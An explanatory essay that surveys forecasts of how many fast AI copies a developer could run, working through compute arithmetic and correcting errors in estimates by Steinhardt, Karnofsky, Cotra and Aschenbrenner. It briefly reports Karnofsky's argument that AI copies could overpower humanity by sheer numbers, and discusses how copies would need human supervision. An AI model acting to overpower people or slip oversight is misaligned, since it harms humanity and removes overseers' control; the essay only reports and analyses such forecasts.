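# Counting fast AI copies: forecasts of a datacenter full of AI researchers, 2023 to 2026

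## The argument in outline and its terms

Forecasts of an AI workforce estimate how much work the developer of a large AI model could get from running many copies of it at once. Most of the well-known ones appeared between 2022 and 2026. Their estimates are in millions of workers or millions of years of work, and they differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because their authors disagree about the future and partly because they count different things.

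The argument is that training a large model takes many chips, and the same chips can then run many copies of the finished model. Each copy may work faster than a person. A single developer would therefore have a very large workforce almost as soon as the model is ready. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train the model can go on to run millions of instances of it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

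Later forecasts mostly concern one use of this workforce, AI research, and their argument needs a further step, that AI will improve faster if the copies work on improving it. Tom Davidson took that step in a report on the speed of AI takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He guessed that human-level AI would raise the effort going into AI software more than tenfold. By software he meant how much a given amount of computing achieves, which was already doubling about once a year, so he expected less than a year to pass between human-level AI and AI far beyond it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a later report from the research group Forethought, argues that soon after AI can do the whole of AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that progress would be much faster as a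 result. Much depends on that last inference, since research may not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers.

### Tokens, FLOP and speed

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. It writes one token at a time, and each new token takes one forward pass, a single run through the network. Computing work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. In a forward pass, each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that hold what the network has learned) is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires about two FLOP per parameter.

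Training produces the model. In a forward pass, the network predicts each token of existing text, and a backward pass then computes how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and together they take about six FLOP per parameter per token. Inference is the use of the finished model, and it needs only the forward pass.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running it takes about two. The compute used to train a model could therefore generate about three times as many tokens as there were in the training text. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because a larger model takes proportionally more compute per token both to train and to run. The number of tokens that could be generated thus depends on the amount of training text, which developers have tended to increase along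 with model size. Lukas Finnveden explains in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) that, as a result, the more compute a model takes to train, the more copies of it the training hardware can run, even though each copy of a larger model takes more compute.

The ratio is rough. Chips generating text token by token spend much of their time moving data, so inference takes more chip time than expected from its FLOP count. Lower numerical precision reduces that time, as does distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the large one.

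A copy is one running instance of a trained model, working on its own stream of text or actions. Its serial speed is the number of tokens it produces per second. Throughput is the number of tokens all copies together produce per second, which equals the number of copies times their serial speed.

Copies are easy to confuse with the machines that run them. The forecasts count each stream of work as a copy, and a few dozen GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) with a model loaded onto them usually work on many streams at once. According to Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. The training GPUs could therefore run around a thousand instances, which is far fewer than a million, but those instances would usually run many more copies.

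To convert tokens into workers, a forecaster also needs a human thinking rate, the number of words or tokens per minute to assign to a thinking person. Dividing throughput by that rate gives the number of human-equivalents, which measures the amount of output but not skill. Davidson separates skill from quantity in his definition of "readily automate", which requires that AI do the task well enough and that there be enough copies to replace everybody who now does it.

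Finnveden argues that if the number of copies is going to be enormous, AI could overtake human researchers in total contribution while each token is still worth much less than a second of a researcher's thought. The copies would do this by thinking at length, splitting problems into small pieces, and generating many candidate solutions and picking one. He explicitly assumes that numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, humans would continue to dominate AI research until the models finally "get it", and the models would then overtake them by a huge margin.

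### A worked example

This example uses an invented model with 500 billion parameters, so one forward pass takes a trillion FLOP (10¹²). Its developer trains it for six months on 100 trillion tokens, at three trillion FLOP per token, for a total of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The example also assumes that a person thinks at ten tokens a second, day and night, which is about 300 million tokens a year.

The training compute could generate 300 trillion tokens of output. At 300 million tokens per person per year, that is one million years of human thinking. The training overhang is the output that the training compute could generate, expressed in human years.

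The cluster took six months to spend this much compute on training, so it would take about six months to spend the same amount on inference. It can therefore deliver a million years of thinking every half-year, as much as two million people who never stop to sleep. In tokens, its throughput is about 20 million a second. The developer can divide that up in different ways:

| Copies | Serial speed (tokens per second) | Speed against a person | Throughput (tokens per second) | Human-equivalents |
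|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 10 | 1× | 20 million | 2 million |
| 200,000 | 100 | 10× | 20 million | 2 million |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 100× | 20 million | 2 million |

Every row describes the same hardware doing the same amount of work. The choice between many slow copies and fewer fast ones hardly matters for a job that splits into independent pieces. But if each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof, 20,000 fast copies will finish sooner. On real hardware, running fewer, faster copies usually reduces total throughput, so the figures in the last column would be somewhat lower towards the bottom of the table.

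Finnveden redescribes an estimate of his own in the same way. He supposes that a quarter of the world's AI chips, as of his writing, spend a year training one model, and calculates that the same chips could then run it to produce at least 23 million tokens a second. He describes this output first as 23 million models in parallel, then as about 500,000 streams at 50 tokens a second each.

A cluster's size in human-equivalents is calculated from its throughput, so it already includes the speed of the copies. Multiplying it by that speed again is a mistake. For example, if a cluster is worth two million human-equivalents and its copies run at ten times human speed, it has 200,000 copies. Multiplying the two million by ten counts the speed twice and gives a false total of twenty million.

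*How much is 1.8 million years of work?* makes this mistake in a footnote. The essay tries to give a feel for a 2023 forecast by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose headline figure is in the title. It discusses his estimate that a million copies would get through about 2,500 years of learning in a day, and the footnote adds that the figure would be around 13,500 years with the fivefold speed-up that Steinhardt also predicts. But Steinhardt's million was a count of copies at human speed. If they all ran five times faster, the hardware would need five times the throughput, or else there would be only 200,000 of them. The essay bases its own comparisons on the 2,500 figure, so the error affects only the footnote. A quick test for any such multiplication is whether the total number of tokens per second went up, since the workforce grows only if it does.

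### Stock and rate

"A million years of work" is a stock, the total work that a given compute budget can produce, while "two million workers" is a rate, which the cluster sustains for as long as it runs. That rate equals about 170,000 years of work per month.

Converting the stock to a rate means dividing it by a length of time, and the natural choice is the length of the training run. If the invented developer had spent the same 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, the overhang would still be a million years, but the cluster would have to be twice as large and would provide four million human-equivalents. If the run had taken a year, the cluster would provide one million.

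There is some reason to think the time can't be very long. *The longest training run* considers a researcher with a deadline who is deciding when to start. Waiting brings better chips for the same money but leaves less time to use them. It puts the useful limit for a training run at 14 to 15 months, because a longer run would lose out to one that began later with better hardware and algorithms. If that is right, the training hardware can get through its own overhang in 15 months at most, and a stock of a million years means a standing workforce of at least 800,000.

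The training budget also doesn't limit the total compute available for running the model. The chips still work after they have produced output equal to that budget, and their owner can keep running them or buy more. A developer that rents its chips, however, may have spent everything on training and have no hardware left to run anything. The usual answer is that whoever could raise the money for a speculative training run could raise at least as much again once the model had proved itself. That seems likely enough, but it is a claim about investors that the FLOP arithmetic doesn't support.

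A "year" of work can also mean different numbers of hours. A human-equivalent that thinks around the clock works 8,760 hours a year, while *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* assumes that a person works 2,000. On that basis, the two million human-equivalents in the example work as many hours as nearly nine million employees.

### Cotra in 2020, Karnofsky in 2022

These calculations grew out of an attempt to date the arrival of powerful AI. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She started with the compute needed to run the model, which she put at around 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. A subjective second is the amount of thinking a person does in one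 second, however long the computer takes to do it. She multiplied this figure by the number of subjective seconds of experience the model would need in training. Under the hypotheses she gave the most weight, the median was between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long a stretch of experience it takes to tell whether the model is doing well.

That formula already implies the overhang. Dividing the training compute by the compute per second needed to run one copy gives the length of the training experience. This ranges from 10¹⁵ seconds (about 30 million years) to 10²² seconds (about 300 trillion years). The uncertainty about training, a factor of ten million, therefore carries over in full to the number of copies.

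Cotra also treated speed as something that researchers choose. She noted that the number of parameters is a property of the network, whereas researchers can often control how many forward passes it makes per second. She thought that 0.1 to 10 passes a second would be enough for human speed, based partly on the fact that people speak at about 2.5 words a second, read at about 4 and type at slightly more than 1. These rates differ enough that careful forecasters can disagree about the human thinking rate. The same throughput corresponds to more than three times as many people at typing speed as at reading speed.

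Holden Karnofsky used the ratio of training compute to running compute to estimate how many copies of an AI could run at once. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity by outnumbering it. He assumed that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP, millions of times what the language model GPT-3 needed in 2020, and that running it takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time for one copy. He wrote of "several hundred million copies for about a year each", although the claim has also circulated as 100 million copies. He put this at over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

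The 300 million years is a total amount of work, and comparing it with headcounts treats it as a yearly rate. That is fair if the training run lasted about a year. The figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for running each copy is more questionable. Karnofsky describes it as about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, which fits her figure for the brain. For the model itself she used 10¹⁶, and at that rate his 10³⁰ FLOP would provide about 3 million years, a hundredth as many. He held that her central assumptions would make the total larger, and they can, because they also call for far more training compute. He assumes that the copies think at human speed, so the threat he describes comes entirely from their number.

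Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra's headline forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, and notes that she had moved her forecast to 2040 by 2022. If human-level AI arrives earlier because it takes a smaller training run than she expected, the training cluster can run fewer copies of it, as Finnveden points out. He adds that a small run would have used only a small share of the world's chips, leaving plenty for the developer to buy or rent afterwards.

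## The 2023 calculation: 1.8 million years of work

In June 2023, about three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Steinhardt (2023) forecast the large language models of 2030 in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*. GPT-4 had surprised many people with its coding and writing, and an earlier model, Minerva, had surprised him and many competitive forecasters with its mathematics. He preferred to measure how fast each quantity had been growing and extend that growth, allowing for what might slow it down or speed it up. He thought people kept going wrong by taking the best current system and adding whatever improvement felt reasonable.

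He forecast that the system, which he called GPT-2030, would think about five times as fast as a person, and that its developer would have enough compute for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. He also argued that the copies could pool what they learn. His ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of his predictions, and he warned that they were probably too narrow.

### How fast a person thinks

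Steinhardt considered five figures for the human thinking rate. People speak at about 160 words a minute, read at about 300, and can follow sped-up recordings at around 400. The other two figures came from a study by Korba, who found that people think in flashes of a few words. The rate is 380 words a minute if one counts only the words in the flashes, and about 4,200 if one expands each flash into the full sentence it stands for.

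He chose 380 words a minute because most of the candidates fell between 300 and 400. At four tokens to every three words, that is about 500 tokens a minute, or a little over eight a second.

Language models mostly write out their reasoning in full sentences, so there is a case for comparing them with the expanded rate. That rate is about eleven times the one he assumed, so the 1.8 million years would shrink to about 160,000. He noted that models were wordy, so each of their words conveyed less than a human word, but also that they were producing finished text, such as code, that a person would take much longer to write. He didn't put a number on either effect. He also suspected that two tokens per word might be more realistic than four tokens for every three words, which would cut every estimate of human-equivalents by a third.

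To measure the models' speed, his collaborator Lev McKinney asked each one to count up from 1, stopped it after 100 to 1,900 tokens, and fitted a straight line to the times. The slope of the line gives the time per token without the initial delay. In early April 2023, GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the assumed human rate, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 1,641. McKinney also timed Pythia, a family of open models, on a single GPU and found that a model with ten times the parameters ran about four times slower.

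Models in 2030 would be larger, which slows them down, but they would run on better chips and software. After more than ten hours with the data, Steinhardt was still very unsure which effect would be larger. His median forecast was five times human speed, partly because he saw little practical benefit in going much faster, and his range was from half human speed to twenty times. At least one model reached his median before 2030. A commenter on his post reported that the November 2023 version of GPT-4 ran at around 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after release, six times Steinhardt's estimate of human speed, but later at only about 1,200.

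### From GPT-3 to 2030

The estimate of 1.8 million years starts with GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a forward pass on one token. The training compute would therefore be enough to process about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute would process about 263 million tokens in a year, so GPT-3's training overhang comes to about 3,400 years.

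Steinhardt then estimated the training compute for a model in 2030. An extrapolation from over 500 earlier models gave 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range from 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10³⁰. The forecasting platform Metaculus gave a lower estimate, 2.3 × 10²⁷. He used the geometric mean of the two central estimates, 10²⁸ FLOP, about 33,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

The overhang grows much more slowly than the budget. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a developer should increase parameters and training text in the same proportion. Training compute is proportional to their product, so each grows as the square root of the budget. The overhang depends only on the amount of text, so it grows at the same rate. The square root of 33,000 is about 180, so a budget 33,000 times larger raises the overhang from 3,400 years to roughly 620,000.

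GPT-3 also had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Steinhardt estimated that a model a quarter of the size, trained on four times as much text, would have made better use of the same compute. It would also have had four times the overhang. Future developers would presumably avoid this mistake, so he multiplied by four and got 2.5 million years.

A more direct calculation gives nearly the same result. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio that Finnveden uses, 10²⁸ FLOP would train a model of about 9 trillion parameters on about 180 trillion tokens. The same compute could generate three times as many tokens, equivalent to about 2.1 million years of human thinking. The results differ mainly because GPT-3 was about 3.4 times too large by this ratio, and Steinhardt rounded that figure up to four.

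Finally, he adjusted for a shortage of text. If developers ran out of high-quality text in 2026 and could use nothing else, training sets would grow only eightfold by 2030, and so would the overhang. Alternatively, models could write their own training data. He considered a method that generates 32 chains of reasoning for each problem and keeps about five for training. Each chain kept takes 6.4 forward passes to generate and the equivalent of two more for the backward pass, a total of 8.4 instead of the usual three. Training therefore takes 2.8 times as much compute, and multiplying by the square root of 2.8 raises the overhang's growth from 180-fold to about 300-fold. He guessed that the true growth would be between 12-fold and 200-fold, with a central estimate of 100-fold.

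| Step | Multiplier | Years of human thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | | 3,400 |
| Square-root growth to 10²⁸ FLOP | 180 | 620,000 |
| Correction for GPT-3's size | 4 | 2.5 million |
| Limits on data (growth of 100 instead of 180) | 0.56 | 1.4 million |
| Published estimate | | 1.8 million |

The last step doesn't quite produce 1.8 million. Multiplying 3,400 by 4 and by 100 gives about 1.4 million, and reaching 1.8 million would take growth of about 130-fold. Steinhardt doesn't explain the difference. His published range of 0.4 to 10 million doesn't come from the 12-fold and 200-fold limits either, since those would give about 160,000 and 2.7 million. He got it by widening an earlier range of 0.8 to 9 million, which reflected his uncertainty about the training budget. A discrepancy of a quarter matters little when the range spans a factor of 25, but it does make the second digit of 1.8 unreliable.

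The forecast was less dramatic than it sounds, because he guessed that GPT-4 already had an overhang of 130,000 years, about a fourteenth as much. It was also lower than most earlier estimates. He thought even a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, the size Karnofsky had assumed, would provide closer to 18 million copies for a year than 100 million. He attributed most of the difference between his estimate and those of Cotra and Davidson to the shortage of data.

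That shortage now looks less severe. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens will be available for training by 2030, if images, video and audio count as well as text. Even the low figure is more than twice the 180 trillion that a 10²⁸ FLOP model would need. Epoch AI also thinks chip production could support a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP or more. With a run of 10²⁹ FLOP and no data shortage, Steinhardt's method would give about 8 million years, near the top of his range. Epoch AI's figures are for what is feasible, though, and a developer might not spend that much.

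The method also depends on developers continuing to use more text as they build larger models. Metaculus forecasters expected the largest model of 2030 to have 2.5 × 10¹⁵ parameters. Steinhardt noted that dividing training compute by the compute needed to run a model that size gives an overhang no larger than GPT-3's. He set this result aside because the largest model is often not the best one. He was probably right about that, but the example shows how far the overhang could fall if developers used their compute to make models larger instead of training them on more text.

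### Trading copies for speed

Steinhardt forecast that each copy would run at five times human speed if the developer wanted as much output as possible from its chips. A developer can make each copy faster by spreading each forward pass over more GPUs, but this leaves fewer copies and wastes some of the hardware. In an earlier post, *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, he calculated that each copy can run k² times as fast if the developer accepts a k-fold loss of throughput.

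One copy that runs k² times as fast replaces k³ copies. With k = 2, one copy at four times the speed replaces eight, and the hardware produces half as many tokens. With k = 5, one copy at 25 times the speed replaces 125, and the hardware produces a fifth as many tokens. A model that normally runs at five times human speed would then run at 125 times human speed.

The exponents come from matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a forward pass. GPUs can share a large multiplication by taking a block each. If a block has side s, its arithmetic grows as s³, but the data the GPU must move grows only as s². Making the side k times shorter gives k³ blocks, so k³ GPUs can work on them at once. Each GPU then has k³ times less arithmetic but only k² times less data to move. Once data movement is the limit, the whole multiplication finishes k² times faster, and each GPU does useful arithmetic for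 only 1/k of the time.

Up to a point, the work can be spread over more GPUs with very little loss of efficiency. The main multiplication in GPT-3 uses a matrix of 12,288 by 49,152 numbers, and an A100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2020, can work on a block as small as 1,024 by 1,024 before memory bandwidth limits its speed. The matrix divides into 12 × 48 = 576 such blocks, enough for 72 machines with eight GPUs each. In principle GPT-3 could run 72 times as fast on all of them as on a single machine, and Steinhardt estimated 30 times after overheads. He expected such speed-ups to get harder on newer chips, because their arithmetic speed had grown faster than their memory bandwidth, so each GPU needs larger blocks to stay busy.

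The rule ignores network latency, the minimum time a message between chips takes, however short it is. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* agrees that without latency, developers could keep quadrupling the speed each time they doubled the cost per token, but it finds that latency is a critical bottleneck for fast inference. Smaller blocks reduce the amount of data to send, but not this minimum time. At 125 times human speed, a copy has to produce just over 1,000 tokens a second. If the model has 100 layers, each layer gets less than ten microseconds per token, including communication between chips. Steinhardt thought speed-ups of at least 100-fold were likely possible, so the 25-fold speed-up in this example was conservative by his own estimate.

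Finnveden found that real systems ran much slower than Steinhardt's earlier calculations implied, which suggests more caution. The theory implied about 1,400 tokens a second for Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. The best published result that Finnveden knew of was about 34 tokens a second, for Google's PaLM. PaLM is a much larger model, but in Steinhardt's analysis only the number of layers should slow a model down, and PaLM has only about one and a half times as many as Chinchilla. GPT-4 usually delivered 20 tokens a second or fewer. Steinhardt had added a correction saying that his final numbers could be wrong by up to a factor of ten, but even an error that large would not explain the whole gap.

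This objection hardly affects the fivefold speed, because Steinhardt based that forecast on measurements. Five times his human rate is about 42 tokens a second, close to the 50 Finnveden assumes for future models. The 125-fold speed has much weaker support because it relies entirely on the k² rule. Leopold Aschenbrenner used a similar trade-off the following year.

### Could the work be done in 2.4 months?

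Steinhardt wrote that copies running at five times human speed would do the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, a figure he got by dividing a year by five. This implies 1.8 million copies all running at that speed. Another calculation in the same post shows that they would need much more hardware than the training cluster has.

There he assumed that the training run lasts at most 1.2 years, a limit he took from *The longest training run*. A cluster that can do 1.8 million years of work in 1.2 years can run 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5 million copies at human speed. If the copies run five times as fast, the same chips can support only a fifth as many:

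- 1.5 million human-equivalents ÷ 5 = 300,000 copies
- 300,000 copies × 5 = 1.5 million years of work per year
- 1.8 million years ÷ 1.5 million per year = 1.2 years

To finish in 2.4 months, or 0.2 years, the developer would need 1.8 million ÷ 0.2 = 9 million human-equivalents, six times what the training cluster can provide.

At full throughput, the training cluster takes as long to work through its overhang as it took to train the model, so the claim would hold if training had taken only 2.4 months:

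| Length of training run | Human-equivalents | Copies at 5× human speed | Time for 1.8 million years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 months | 1.5 million | 300,000 | 14.4 months |
| 6 months | 3.6 million | 720,000 | 6 months |
| 2.4 months | 9 million | 1.8 million | 2.4 months |

The total amount of computation is the same whether the work takes 2.4 months or 14.4, so a developer that rents chips by the hour could rent six times as many for a sixth of the time and pay about the same. But Steinhardt based his argument for the workforce on the chips that whoever trained the model would still have, and those are too few to finish the work in 2.4 months.

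Steinhardt thought a developer with strong reasons might run ten times as many copies as its training hardware allowed, and six times is within that limit. By his rough estimate, GPT-4's training had used about 0.01 percent of the world's computing power, but he expected future training runs to use a larger share, which would leave less to buy. More recently, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that companies like OpenAI could run around 7 million digital workers on tasks that AI can already do, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI calls the calculation speculative, and its "workers" may not match Steinhardt's human-equivalents, but the estimate makes 9 million by 2030 look plausible for a developer's whole stock of chips.

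At 125 times human speed, the work would take even longer, because the training cluster's throughput would fall to a fifth, or 300,000 human-equivalents. That is enough for 2,400 copies (300,000 ÷ 125). Each copy would do a year of thinking in about three days, but together they would need six years to do 1.8 million years of work.

Steinhardt made another mistake when he wrote that the developer could run a fifth as many copies at 125 times human speed, and so get a year's work from each of 360,000 agents in three days. Setting k = 5 cuts throughput to a fifth, but it cuts the number of copies to 1/125. That leaves 14,400, even if one starts from his 1.8 million copies at five times human speed. Tom Davidson noticed the error, and a commenter who passed it on said the original figure amounted to "getting compute for free". Steinhardt corrected his post, but the version on the forum LessWrong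 still had the old number.

None of these figures allows for the extra chip time it takes to generate text rather than read it. A comment under *How much AI inference can we do* describes a test with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on eight H100 GPUs. The system could read about 100,000 tokens a second but write only about 3,200, because for every new token the chips had to fetch stored data about all the text so far. The prompts were long and the commenter hadn't tuned the system carefully, so this result is probably close to the worst case. A slowdown that large would reduce the 1.5 million human-equivalents to about 50,000.

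Steinhardt also reached a million copies by starting from demand. ChatGPT had 13 million users a day in January 2023. If each of them asked for a few minutes' worth of text, the service was producing about 50,000 person-days of text every day. With twenty times as many users, it would produce a million person-days of text a day, and the company would need enough hardware to do so. This estimate depends on AI services becoming very popular, rather than on the training budget or the efficiency of the chips. Most of that hardware would be busy serving customers.

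### What the copies would be able to do

Steinhardt expected GPT-2030 to be better than people at some tasks, including coding, hacking and mathematics, and worse at others that people find easy. He therefore called it a sped-up worker and warned against picturing a sped-up human. This unevenness was one of three limits he put on the workforce. Another was that simulated workers running experiments still have to wait for data from the world, which takes time and compute to collect.

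He thought autonomy was a main bottleneck. The models of 2023 could reason for a few thousand tokens before they got stuck. He guessed, very roughly, that GPT-2030 would manage several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside direction. At five times human speed, someone would have to check each copy every few hours.

If each of the 300,000 copies on the training cluster needed a supervisor's attention every five hours, there would be 60,000 requests an hour. If each request took a person ten minutes, 10,000 people would have to be on duty at any moment. Running the copies faster wouldn't help much either. At 125 times human speed, a copy would finish three days of thinking in about 35 minutes and then wait for its supervisor. Automatic checks could replace many of these people, but only in fields where a program can tell good work from bad.

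Steinhardt therefore expected the largest effects where the model is strong, data is quick to collect, and the work either splits into reliable pieces or has an automatic test. Mathematics fits best, because it needs no experiments and a proof is either valid or not. He noted that the United States has only about 3,000 mathematicians and thought GPT-2030 could produce at least ten times their annual output every few days. The training cluster could supply that much work if the copies run at five times human speed. In three days they would do about 12,000 years of round-the-clock thinking, equivalent to over 50,000 working years of 2,000 hours. However, each copy could do at most 15 days of human-speed thinking on a problem in that time. At 125 times human speed, each could do about a year of thinking, but there would be only 2,400 copies, and together they would work about three and a half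 times as many hours as the mathematicians work in a year.

His forecast for machine learning was far more modest than a field in which 1.5 million AI researchers work without people. He thought the model would write the code, run the experiments, and produce the plots and write-ups, while graduate students and research scientists chose the direction and judged the results. A graduate student in 2030 might have the resources that a professor with several strong students had in 2023. He thought the impact could be larger if the model could run on its own for long periods.

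### Replies to the forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected to the date. He commented that if GPT-2030 would massively accelerate AI research, a model from 2027 would already accelerate it substantially, so systems with GPT-2030's abilities would arrive before 2030. This is a general problem for Steinhardt's method, because he extended trends that human researchers had produced, and those trends can't be used to predict progress once models do much of the research. The problem is more serious the more the models of the late 2020s help. Steinhardt expected people to keep directing the work, so he had reason to expect a smaller effect than Kokotajlo did.

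They also disagreed about how long a model could work alone. Kokotajlo predicted that once a model could work reliably for a subjective day on many different tasks, what it had learned would carry over, and it would soon manage weeks, months and years. Another commenter thought that an employee who reports to a manager every few days could usually carry on alone, but would gradually lose track of what the manager wants. If that is the main reason for checking in, more capable copies would still have to stop and ask, and their speed would still depend on their supervisors.

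Some critics doubted how skilled the models would become. On Twitter, a researcher who posts as xuan agreed that models would get faster and that developers were already running many in parallel. But xuan pointed to experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind GPT-4, learned shortcuts that imitated multi-step reasoning without learning the general procedure. The researcher didn't believe that more data or compute would fix this. Others replied that seven years was long enough to find a better type of network. Steinhardt's estimate of 1.8 million years is compatible with either view, because it measures only how much text the model could produce.

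Finnveden had a similar amount of output in mind, 23 million tokens a second compared with about 12.5 million from Steinhardt's 1.5 million copies at human speed. But he expected individual copies to still be mediocre, or good only at particular things, when AI first contributed more to research than people do.

He thought this would make early systems easier to supervise than their total output suggests, since a mediocre copy's written reasoning would seldom contain a leap that a person couldn't have made. He expected this advantage to be brief because stronger models would soon follow. There might be no such advantage if the first useful systems are specialists, since people may be unable to follow a model's reasoning on a subject where it is far better than they are. GPT-2030, with its superhuman coding and mathematics, looks more like one of these specialists.

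Rose Hadshar took the forecast as given. In *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, she added up the hours that various groups of people work in a day, counting 8,760 hours as a year. All the world's AI researchers together do nearly 200 years of work a day. Google DeepMind does a year and a half, OpenAI almost ten months, and Anthropic almost four months. By Steinhardt's estimate, a million copies would do 2,500 years of work a day, more than ten times as much as all AI researchers and around a thousand times as much as the three companies combined.

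She also calculated that doing 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months would take about 40 million people, close to the entire labour force of Germany and more than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers. This comparison repeats the mistake about the calendar, because the training cluster provides only a sixth of the necessary output. That is equivalent to about 6.6 million people working ordinary hours, or between a fifth and a quarter of the world's software engineers. Her comparison with AI researchers still holds, because the cluster would do about 4,100 years of work a day, roughly twenty times as much as all of them combined.

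## 2024: one hundred million automated researchers

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that by 2027 a leading AI developer could run the equivalent of about 100 million AI researchers. He made the case in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second part of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. These automated researchers would work on AI day and night, and he thought they could make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. This would produce AI vastly more capable than people, probably before 2030.

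The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and Aschenbrenner tried to put numbers on that idea. Steinhardt had treated AI research as one of several uses for a workforce in 2030, and he expected people to keep choosing its direction. Aschenbrenner moved the date three years earlier and expected the copies to take over AI research entirely. He measured their output in years of ordinary algorithmic progress, whereas Steinhardt had used years of work.

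It is too early to judge his dates fully. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades the essay's major predictions against evidence from mid-2026. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, is unrelated to the size of the workforce.

Aschenbrenner focused on AI research because he thought AI could speed up its own progress without automating everything else. Biology needs laboratories and factories need robots, but an AI researcher reads papers, thinks of questions, writes code for experiments and interprets the results, all on a computer. Some of the field's largest advances were also very simple, such as residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The staff of AI labs know this job better than any other, so they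 are well placed to train models to do it.

### Counting researchers by the price of tokens

Steinhardt had started from the compute used to train a model. Aschenbrenner started from the number of chips he expected to exist for running models, and used a market price to work out how much text they could generate. The full sum is in a footnote:

- By 2027 there are tens of millions of A100-equivalents, meaning chips that together do as much computing as that many A100s. Each costs about $1 an hour.
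- GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4, costs about 3 cents per thousand tokens, so a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens.
- The fleet therefore generates about a trillion tokens an hour.
- A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 tokens an hour, so the fleet is worth about 200 million human-equivalents.
- Half the chips are set aside for experiments, which leaves 100 million.

A trillion tokens an hour takes 30 million chips at this price, and dividing by 6,000 gives about 170 million, which he rounded up. "Tens of millions" could just as well mean 20 million chips or 60 million, which would make the workforce about 55 million or 170 million. Aschenbrenner wrote that the exact numbers don't matter much, because he only wanted to show that the scale was plausible. He also calculated that the fleet could write 24 trillion tokens a day, close to the 30 trillion in a public archive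 of web pages with the duplicates removed.

He expected training clusters alone to exceed 10 million A100-equivalents by 2027, and the fleets that run finished models to be much larger. He compared the resulting workforce with the few hundred researchers at one leading lab. That comparison holds only if one developer controls the whole fleet and uses it for research, but most of its chips would normally be serving customers.

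The human thinking rate is a rough guess. He suggested that readers consider their own internal monologue, and settled on 100 tokens a minute as the right order of magnitude. That is a fifth of Steinhardt's rate, and this difference alone makes the estimated workforce five times as large.

A price that covers the seller's costs already accounts for the extra chip time that generating text takes, which a FLOP count leaves out. But the price is from 2024, for a model far weaker than an automated researcher, so Aschenbrenner also had to assume that the best models would cost about the same per token until 2027.

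He gave two reasons. First, prices had held steady or fallen so far: GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price. The second reason involves effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, if effective compute grows 10,000-fold, models become 100 times larger, so each token takes 100 times as much computation. But he estimated that about half of the growth in effective compute (counted in factors of ten) comes from better algorithms, which here means a 100-fold gain in efficiency. That gain cancels the increase if it applies to running models as well as training them, which he acknowledged is often but not always the case.

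The price comparisons are weaker evidence than the scaling argument because the calculation depends on chip time per token staying the same, which a steady token price doesn't guarantee. If an A100-equivalent cost 50 cents an hour in 2027 and token prices hadn't changed, each chip would be producing half as many tokens, and the estimate would fall from 100 million researchers to 50 million.

Aschenbrenner also expected future models to think at greater length, and wrote that equating a person's thinking with 100 tokens a minute already accounts for this. That is true only if a model needs about 100 tokens to match a minute of human thought. If it needs 1,000, the fleet is equivalent to 10 million researchers.

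### What came from the 2023 forecast

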